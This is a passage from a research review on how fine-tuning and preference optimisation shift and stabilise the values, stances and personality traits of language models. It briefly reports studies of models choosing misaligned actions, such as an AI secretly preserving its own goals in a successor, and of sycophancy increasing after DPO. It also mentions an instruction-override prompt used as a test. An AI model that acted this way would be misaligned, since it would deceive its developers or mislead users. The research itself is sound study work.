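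Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to shift each of the ten values in two small tuned models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a shift as successful if it was comparable to the differences between national populations. Although they describe models as stubbornly resisting correction, a prompt alone was enough on a separate safety dataset for 17 of the 20 combinations of value and model. The exceptions were Tradition in both models and Security in the Llama model.

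*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts that favoured individual rights with prompts that favoured government power. Across models, default support for limiting rights did not appear to correlate with how much that support shifted when prompted. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had the second-lowest default support but shifted the most.

Larger comparisons suggest that tuning can make some kinds of steering harder. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. The chat template is unlikely to explain the difference, because they tried three prompt formats for the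 tuned models and kept the best result.

The losses were sometimes small. When the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, from about 41% or 42%. This task is also harder than playing a strategist or an environmentalist, because the model has to infer the person's outlook from examples. A tuned model could therefore be worse at this inference even if it follows named roles well.

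Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the link between a narrow default and steering by training separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six cultural divides. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two possible actions, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. After training, they asked the models new questions, both neutrally and with an instruction to take a particular side.

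The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. They were good at taking either side when told to at first, but became worse at taking the untrained side with more training. Most of these failures weren't simply refusals, because the model also couldn't identify which answer matched the requested side.

The researchers then gave the Llama models a little extra training on identifying the matching answers for both sides. The models' success at following either instruction on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while they mostly kept their trained default. The extra training used prompts worded much like the steering prompts, which may have helped. Still, the models had a narrow default both before and after this step, and could be steered only after it. The training that set the default was deliberately one-sided, unlike a developer's usual mix of goals,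 so it shows how tuning can affect a model's flexibility rather than how it usually does.

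## Which stage of training sets the expressed values

Kovač and colleagues compared tuning methods mostly across different model families. A better test is to follow the same base model through each stage of tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts*, using Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion.

The researchers first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 500 training steps on WildChat and every 100 on Alpaca. After fine-tuning, they trained the models further with preference optimisation.

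### How the researchers measured a change of stance

The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates gives three numbers per topic, for example 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose on abortion. The researchers' judgments agreed with GPT-4o's 92% of the time in a sample of 100 answers.

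They calculated two measures for each stance on each topic:

- **Drift magnitude** is the stance's probability at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start.
- **Drift time** is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

If support for abortion rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.15. If support first comes close enough to its peak after 90 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.09.

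If a model's stance shifts in opposite directions on different questions within a topic, the shifts cancel out in the drift magnitude. A short drift time also means little when the magnitude is small, because the stance was near its extreme all along.

### Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

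The datasets differ in the same way. Among items similar to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Neither dataset was designed to teach values. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat items, 62% were refusals to take a side and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on these items may learn to avoid the question rather than to hold a moderate view.

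### Preference optimisation on popular datasets

For the next stage, the researchers used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular collections of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. They compared the algorithms DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF) and SimPO. PPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and DPO also measures change relative to that point. SimPO does not use the starting point and only requires the better answer to score higher than the other by a set margin.

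The table shows how much the probability of a neutral answer changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift. That seems fair for most of the table, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised support on immigration by less, 0.15, although the topics differ.

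According to the researchers, the two answers in a pair usually take much the same stance and differ mainly in style, so training on them does little to change the model's values.

### Preference data that disagree about values

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the training favoured the supporting answers, and the other favoured the opposing answers. The table shows the change in the probability of the favoured stance, averaged over the 11 topics using the published figures.

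| Model and earlier fine-tuning | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B, Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B or Qwen3 4B, Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

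The last two rows list both models because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for them, which probably means at least one set is a mistake.

The researchers conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from supervised fine-tuning and that SimPO changes them modestly. They say DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours, but only partly shifts the model towards a stance it doesn't favour. The figures only partly support this account. PPO barely moved the models trained on WildChat, but it shifted the Alpaca-trained model towards opposition even more than DPO did. DPO also raised the WildChat-trained Llama's opposition on abortion by 0.90, a nearly complete change of stance.

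Some of DPO's larger effect may come from its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rather than from the algorithm. The researchers followed the recommended settings for each method, which made the learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO.

Still, preference optimisation can clearly change a model's stances when the preferred responses in the data express different ones. The small changes on popular datasets seem to result from the data at least as much as from the method.

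In this study supervised fine-tuning always came first, so its large effect could have come from its position. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, it also had a strong effect when it came later. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans, and varied each party's share of the training examples. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture (40% to 60% from either party) could undo the first, however one-sided the first had been. With DPO, balanced data left models close to where they started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

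### Personality traits and the content of the tuning data

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast between stages, using TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The test covers the Big Five and three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each question has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks a "high" option.

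The two versions of Tulu 2 are Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning and then after DPO. Averaged over three prompt wordings, the eight trait scores moved by 21 points after supervised fine-tuning and by about 1 point after DPO. The DPO stage used the UltraFeedback dataset, in which the better and worse answers hardly differed in the traits they expressed.

But their appendix shows that supervised fine-tuning and DPO each moved Mistral 7B's trait scores by 5 to 6 points on average, and that DPO raised its neuroticism score from 23 to 40. The claim that preference optimisation has only a marginal effect on personality therefore doesn't hold for every model they tested.

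Lee and colleagues also compared the content of tuning data with score changes in four matched pairs of models, based on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. They used a classifier to label the data by trait, then subtracted the percentage of "low" examples from the percentage of "high" ones for each trait. Across seven traits, this difference correlated at 0.79 with the average change in the models' scores.

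They excluded openness as an outlier. The data leaned heavily towards low openness, but the models' openness fell by only about 8 points. With openness included, the correlation calculated from the published figures drops to 0.19, and the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is 0.50. Excluding openness leaves only seven points, which are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. The direction of the change still matched the data for all eight traits.

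The contrast between WildChat and Alpaca is better evidence that the data matter, because the researchers changed the dataset but kept the same base model.

### What models read before tuning

But a model already has some leanings when tuning begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the material about AI in their training data. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

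The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action before and after this tuning. The prompts described the model as an AI both times.

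| Reading about AI | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 27% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 12% |

After tuning, the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI shrank from 35.5 to 28.6 percentage points, so about 80% of the effect remained. That share varied with the prompt and was 61% with no system message and 68% with one calling the model helpful, honest and harmless.

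The documents about misbehaving AI had a less lasting effect. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before tuning, but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to target with tuning. When they added the documents only near the end of base training, the tuned models still chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary one, about 47% of the time. Tuning also removed most of the differences between the models in antisocial personality traits.

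Each condition had only one training run. The safety examples in the tuning data mostly concerned misuse by people, and tuning on examples of an AI pursuing its own goals might have removed more of the effect. The researchers report results only after both tuning stages, so the results don't show which stage reduced the effect.

### Changed values and unstable values

*Value Drifts* measures how a model's stances change over training, not how steady they are across contexts. Suppose a model supports the death penalty with probability 0.7 whatever conversation came before, and a training stage lowers this to 0.3, again whatever the conversation. The drift is large, but the stance is perfectly steady across contexts both before and after training. Another model might have zero drift, averaging 0.5 before and after training, yet swing between 0.9 after a chat about crime and 0.1 after a chat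 about prisons.

Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that, with popular datasets, supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change in a model's average stance during tuning. This may help explain why the centre of a model's profile moves after tuning. But they asked their questions without any earlier conversation, so the results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning makes the profile steadier across contexts, or whether preference optimisation affects its steadiness. The study also measures stances on separate topics, which don't show how a model ranks its values.

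Lee and colleagues measured the TRAIT scores with three prompt wordings, which allows a small, direct test of how steady the scores are. The table shows the standard deviation of each trait score across the wordings, averaged over the eight traits.

| Starting model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

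In both models, supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, while DPO helped one and slightly hurt the other. This is weak evidence, because three wordings are very few and scores close to 0 have little room to vary. Tuning doesn't always help, since the standard deviation rose from 5.4 in base OLMo 7B to 8.6 in its tuned version.

Liu and colleagues tested how stable their partisan models' answers were under direct pressure by telling the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that ended up Democratic after two training stages, 39% of answers flipped if the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, had left the model neutral, compared with 14% if it had made the model Democratic and 2% if it had made the model Republican. The pattern was similar but weaker for models that ended up Republican, with 10%, 6% and 2% of answers flipping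 after a neutral, Democratic and Republican first stage, respectively. The training method used in the second stage explained little of the variation.

The first stage may therefore affect how easily a model's answers change, even when later training determines what those answers are. But the label "Democratic" covered every model that agreed with Democrats more than 60% of the time, so some of these models may have been more partisan than others. Ordering a model to give a particular answer is also a very different test from placing it in an unrelated conversation.

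Preference optimisation can also make a model's answers depend more on the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later reinforcement learning. The choice of preference pairs seems to be part of the cause. Training on pairs that favoured a large model's answers over a much smaller model's produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Such a model could keep the same average stance when asked neutrally but change its answer more readily when a user states an opinion.

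Each stage's effect on the variety of a model's answers isn't fixed either. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning sometimes narrowed the range of stories a model wrote more than DPO did, and sometimes less, depending on the training recipe and the model's size.

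## Why the studies disagree, and the reasons proposed for an effect of tuning

Researchers have compared base and tuned models using very different questions, contexts and measures. Two further comparisons concern factual beliefs and prompt sensitivity rather than values. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tests how stable a model's factual beliefs are alongside its other beliefs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much trivial changes to a prompt affect a model. The last column of the table shows how tuned models compared with their base models.

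| Study | What changed | Measure | Matched pairs | Tuned models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues, no persona | Topic of the earlier conversation | Correlation of value rankings | 8 | Steadier in all 8 |
| Kovač and colleagues, with personas | Topic of the earlier conversation | Correlation of persona rankings | 8 | Not consistently different |
| Moore and colleagues | The wording of a question, or the question itself | Divergence of answer probabilities | 6 | Generally less consistent |
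| Serapio-García and colleagues | Self-description and wording | Cronbach's alpha | 6 | More reliable in all 6 |
| Han and colleagues | Short prompt and temperature | Variance of trait answers | 6 | Less variable on five of six traits |
| Song and colleagues | How obvious the portraits are | Share of rating variation due to values | 4 | More orderly, but only on the original portraits |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Form of the answer | Whether ratings predict choices | 13, none usable | Not comparable |
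| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Imagined situation | Spread of value scores | 3 | Less spread out in all 3 |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Pressure to choose | Shift in priorities | 1 | Less affected on three of five values |
| Dies and colleagues | Other statements the model accepts | Share of cases in which a belief survives | 12 | Steadier in 28 of 36 comparisons |
| Qin and colleagues | Letter case and separators in the prompt | Change in the effects of word combinations | Drawn from 50 models | Less sensitive in almost all pairs |

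Most of the results favour tuned models, but only Kovač and colleagues tested whether base and tuned models each keep the same ranking of values after different conversations. The clearest conflict is between their 2024 study and the one by Moore and colleagues from the same year. Kovač and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B had a more stable ranking of values than its base model, while Moore and colleagues found the chat version less consistent. Because both studies tested the same two models, the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

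### How both 2024 findings can be true

Kovač and colleagues kept only the most probable answer to each portrait and correlated the resulting rankings, while Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves. If a base model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options, the context can change its most probable answer while barely changing the probabilities.

Suppose a questionnaire has one portrait for each of five values, and each portrait is rated from 1 to 6. On every portrait, a base model gives its most likely rating a probability of 20% and each of the others 16%. After a chat about chess, a different rating has the 20% probability on every portrait. The tuned model gives its most likely rating 90% and each of the others 2%. After the same chat, its most likely ratings are unchanged, but their probabilities fall to 70% and each of the other ratings rises to 6%.

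| Model | Top ratings of the five values, before | Top ratings, after | Rank correlation | Divergence per portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 6, 2, 5, 4 | −0.10 | 0.003 bits |
| Tuned | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.00 | 0.047 bits |

Measured by correlation, the tuned model is perfectly stable and the base model has no stable profile. But the tuned model's divergence is about 15 times as large, so by that measure the base model is far more consistent. If we take the square root of the divergence, as Moore and colleagues probably did, the tuned model's score is still almost four times as high.

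Both numbers are correct. The correlation measures change relative to the differences between a model's values, while the divergence measures how far the probabilities moved in absolute terms. Weighted by the base model's probabilities, the average ratings of all five values fall between 3.44 and 3.60. The model rates them almost equally, so a tiny change can reorder them. A model with a very weak profile therefore tends to score badly on the correlation and well on the divergence.

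The two studies' measures also favour different behaviour. Moore and colleagues' topic score improves when a model gives similar answers to different questions about one topic, such as euthanasia, but a model has a value profile only if it responds differently to different portraits. A base model whose answers hardly depend on the question, like those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, would be very consistent within a topic but have almost no value profile.

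This second difference can't explain the paraphrase results, because the question's meaning stayed the same and base models still did better in every pair except Llama 3. Hesitancy could explain them, but nobody has shown that it does.

### What a test would look like

Researchers could settle much of this by applying both measures to the same answers from the same model pairs. They would write several conversations in advance, give them to both models in each pair, and record the probabilities of all six ratings for every portrait, averaged over many orders of the options to remove letter bias. From these data, they could calculate the correlation of value rankings, the divergence and the entropy of each answer. They should also include several conversations on the same topic as a baseline for ordinary variation.

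If the tuned models had both higher correlations and higher divergences than the base models, the choice of measure would explain much of the conflict between the studies. If the tuned models had higher correlations and lower divergences, tuning would seem to make the value profile more stable, and Moore and colleagues' result would more likely come from the questions they compared. If the base models had higher correlations and lower divergences, I would suspect that the conflict comes from the formats or the self-written conversations in the study by Kovač and colleagues.

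Zhang, Chen and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their scores took the answer probabilities into account, and the base models still had the wider spread, though only on flattened maps. One of their three model pairs was Llama 2 7B, which both 2024 studies also tested, so the result is some evidence against the idea that base models look unstable only because of how researchers score their top answers.

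### Skill at answering questions

Kovač and colleagues expected tuning to make value profiles more stable because it teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions in a dialogue. If this is the main reason, tuned models should also be more stable on questions unrelated to values, and base models should become as stable as tuned ones when the prompt shows them how to answer.

Qin and colleagues provide some evidence for both. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions from two standard knowledge tests, using five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured how much each combination of words in the question contributed to the model's score for the correct answer, not just whether the answer changed.

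For example, one question asks which animal does not lay eggs. To find the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs", the researchers hide all the other words. They take the score with both words visible, subtract the two scores with only one visible, and add the score with neither visible. They repeat this with another template and divide the change in the effect by the effect's average size across the two templates. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same, about 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it reverses direction.

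A model's sensitivity score is the average relative change in effect over all its important word combinations. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in the template, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.62 to 0.61, a relative change of about 0.03. The combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, a relative change of 2.

Almost all the tuned models had lower scores than their base models. Across the 50 models, scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a tuned model, to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, a base model. These two also differ in size and family, so the gap between them isn't an estimate of the effect of tuning. The maximum score is 2, so even the best score, 1.268, is high. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects reversed or changed by more than a factor of two.

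Worked examples in the prompt also lowered sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first example lowered it the most. This fits the idea that base models are unstable partly because they fail to identify the task. It may also help explain the results of Moore and colleagues, who gave their base models a worked example.

Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models understand what a template is for and concentrate on the question itself. Their experiments show that tuned models are less sensitive, but don't test this explanation. Their measure also expresses changes in each effect relative to that effect's size, so, like a rank correlation, it doesn't rate a hesitant model as more stable just because its absolute changes are small.

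Some results on values don't fit this explanation. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, yet the order of their values changed with the conversation. Better question answering should also have helped models play personas, but Kovač and colleagues found no consistent benefit there. Understanding the questionnaire may be necessary for a stable profile, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

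### Beliefs measured without asking for an answer

If tuned models were only better at answering, their advantage should disappear when researchers don't ask for an answer. Dies and colleagues measured a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to sort statements into true, false and neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words, and the "neither" statements used invented names.

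A model counts as believing a statement if the probe's most likely label is "true". The researchers then paired each belief with every other statement the model didn't reject, in the form "Given x, P." The belief survives a pairing if its probability of being true stays above a threshold. Its stability is

γ(P) = number of pairings in which P survives / number of pairings

If a belief about Paris survives 880 of 1,000 pairings, its stability is 0.88. Tuned models' average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions.

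The researchers compared 12 matched pairs on each of the three subjects, using only statements that both models in a pair believed. The tuned model was more stable in 28 of the 36 comparisons, or 78%. They describe this as a tendency rather than a uniform effect, because its size varied widely and eight comparisons went the other way. The 36 comparisons aren't independent, because each pair appears three times.

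The threshold is another weakness. For each model and subject, it is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes, so a single weakly held belief can set it. The two models in a pair can therefore be judged by different thresholds.

Dies and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicted behaviour. They matched beliefs of similar strength and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. In tuned models, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 settings, although the effect was clearly above zero in only 11. The relationship was weaker in base models, perhaps because they hadn't learned to take part in this kind of conversation, so the score may not measure quite the same thing before and after tuning.

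Even so, the tendency towards stability appeared without any rating scale or answer letters, so skill at answering is probably not the whole explanation. But factual beliefs may behave differently from values. Tuning could strengthen a model's knowledge of where Surat is without making it rank Benevolence and Achievement more consistently.

### Probability concentrated on one answer

Tuned models might also look steadier because they put most of their probability on one answer. Several researchers have measured this concentration directly.

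*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely continuations available to a model at each step. Tuning typically cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. The start matters most in a questionnaire because the first letter or number is the whole answer.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times, and a program grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers were in one group for 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after. The entropy across groups fell from 2.158 to 0.832, on a scale where the maximum, ten answers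 in ten separate groups, is 2.303. The grouping depends on wording, so some of the base model's variety could be the same view in different words.

The cleanest measurement comes from a question with no right answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and N. He calculated the exact probability of every number instead of sampling answers, and he fixed the position of the answer for both base and tuned models. He then measured the distance from an even spread:

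TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

In all 15 matched pairs, tuning increased the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. With numbers up to 30, the share for Gemma-3-4b rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum of 0.967. When its answer began with "Answer:", the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

Ansari also found that tuning strengthened one pattern in the base models' answers and introduced another. Base models already tended not to produce the first and last numbers in the range, and tuned models almost never did. Tuned models also almost never produced multiples of ten inside the range, a pattern the base models didn't show. Tuning didn't make the same number most likely in every model. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

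A tuned model could give a portrait the same rating every time because it has learned to commit to an answer, without having a strong preference. Nobody would infer that a model values 17 because it always says 17. Ansari didn't vary the earlier conversation, so his results show how concentrated the answers are, but not whether they stay the same when the context changes.

Concentrating probability on the top answer could make a model look more stable even if context shifts its probabilities just as strongly as those of a less concentrated model. A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two top answers. If changes of context shift this lead at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model with a lead of 0.1 (close to a 52/48 split) will change its top answer about 42% of the time. A model with a lead of 1 (about 73/27) will change it about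 2% of the time.

Tuning could make a profile more stable either by widening the top answer's lead over the alternatives or by reducing how much context shifts that lead. Researchers can't tell these two effects apart by correlating top answers, but they could by measuring how far the lead moves between contexts.

Concentration doesn't guarantee stability, since a confident model can still reverse its answer, as the tuned Llama 3 did on euthanasia.

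### A default assistant character

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. Tuning trains it to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, whose values might stay the same across conversations.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged each model's activations for each role, then calculated the directions along which the roles differed most.

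The main direction was similar in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were near the other. With no role to play, the models were almost at the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1, set by the most extreme roles, they were 0.03 from the nearest end on this direction, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine. The "Assistant Axis" is the difference between the default activations and the average activations across the roles.

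Pushing a model's activations in the direction associated with the assistant character made it less likely to take on other identities, and pushing them the opposite way made it more likely. The character therefore has some causal influence on the model's behaviour.

But tuning doesn't seem to create the axis. When Lu and colleagues fed the tuned Gemma's answers to its base version, they found nearly the same main directions. This shows that a base model can tell an assistant's words from a ghost's, but not that it would speak as an assistant by default. In base models, the axis favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Tuning may mostly select a character the base model could already represent.

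The researchers conclude that tuning only "loosely tethers" models to this character. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, made them drift away from it, sometimes into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Keeping activations within their normal range on this axis reduced this behaviour without harming the models' abilities.

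If the assistant character steadies the value profile, Kovač and colleagues may have tested tuned models under unusually favourable conditions. Their topics were chess, grammar, history, a poem and a joke, all close to the bounded tasks that keep a model in character. Tuned models' stability advantage over base models could shrink after a conversation about grief.

This explanation also fits the drift of Mixtral-Instruct's Tolkien characters towards the model's neutral profile, since a default character could gradually replace the assigned one. It is less clear why the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models were so unstable, given that Meta had also tuned them as assistants. Perhaps their tuning gave them a recognisable manner without a firm set of priorities.

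Lu and colleagues didn't give their models a values questionnaire, so the link to values is still a guess. Researchers could test it by recording a model's position on the axis just before each questionnaire. If the explanation is right, the profile should change most when the model has drifted furthest, and keeping the activations in their normal range should make the profile more stable.

### Training against unwanted behaviour

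Kovač and colleagues suggested that training against unwanted behaviour makes tuned models worse at playing villains, which would explain why tuning stabilises value profiles only when the model isn't given a persona. The same training would make the model's own profile more stable, and make the profile it expresses when playing a villain such as Sauron more like its own.

More recent results offer partial support. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Power a low priority even in a role that supported Power, but most tuned models in the study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues followed their roles readily. Most of the failures that Dierking and colleagues saw weren't refusals, so a model may play a villain badly because it can't work out what the villain would choose, rather than because its training prevents the choice.

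This explanation is also easy to confuse with the previous one. A strong assistant character would make it harder for a model to play anyone very unlike an assistant, including harmless characters such as bards and hermits, whereas training against unwanted behaviour should mainly affect villains. Researchers could therefore measure rank-order stability separately for villains, harmless but eccentric characters, and characters who resemble assistants. If tuning lowered stability only among the villains, that would favour the explanation of Kovač and colleagues. If it also lowered stability among the bards and hermits, the assistant character would be the more likely cause.

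The comparison would need a similar range of values within each group. Villains who all love power score similarly on it, so small changes in those scores could reorder them even if the model played each one well.

### Training data and the base model

Tuning may matter less than what a model learned before it, as the stable value profile of the base model Qwen-72B suggests. If this holds generally, base models should usually differ from each other more than tuning changes them, and a stable base model should remain stable after tuning.

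Kovač and colleagues suspected that the amount of training text mattered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that value profiles became more compact across generations, from Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B and from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They attribute this to improved training and larger scale, but GPT-2 is a base model and GPT-5 is a tuned one, so the GPT comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and tuning.

The evidence on whether larger models are more stable is mixed. Qin and colleagues found that larger models in the same series were less sensitive to prompts, and the newer models on the Flowers Team's leaderboard show a similar trend for values. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and the stability of factual beliefs. In their study, the subject of the beliefs mattered more than the size of the model. Of the three subjects, city locations were the most stable in 11 of the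 12 tuned models, and the base models showed broadly the same pattern.

Results about prompts may not carry over to values. Qin and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive to prompts than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. Yet Mixtral-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, had the most stable values of the 21 models that Kovač and colleagues tested.

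The quality of the tuning data could matter as much as the base model, as the gap between the two versions of Mistral-Instruct suggests. Good data might help in the ways the other explanations propose, by teaching a model to answer questions or by giving it a more coherent character. A base model could learn both from its original training text if that text included enough chatbot conversations, which might be why Qwen-72B was already stable before tuning.

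Researchers need to vary both the base model and the tuning data to compare their influence. Bhatia and colleagues did this for stances on political topics. Giving the PVQ-40 to models like theirs after several different conversations would show whether the stability of the models' value profiles depends more on the base model or on the tuning data.
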